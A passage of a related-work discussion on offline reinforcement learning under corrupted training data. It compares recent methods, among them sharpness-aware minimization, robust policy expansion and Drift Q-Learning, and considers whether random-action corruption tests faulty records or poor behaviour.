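Recent work has mostly changed the training method or the setting instead of applying trimmed maximum likelihood. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) looks for network weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and reports gains for IQL and RIQL under random and adversarial corruption. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies learners that continue training online, with 30% of the offline data and 50% of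 the online data corrupted.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its method did best at every level on a cube task. In a maze, a competing method, ReBRAC, did better at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%. If the simulator carried out the random actions, the recorded transitions are still accurate, and the test measures how well a learner copes with poor behaviour rather than false records.
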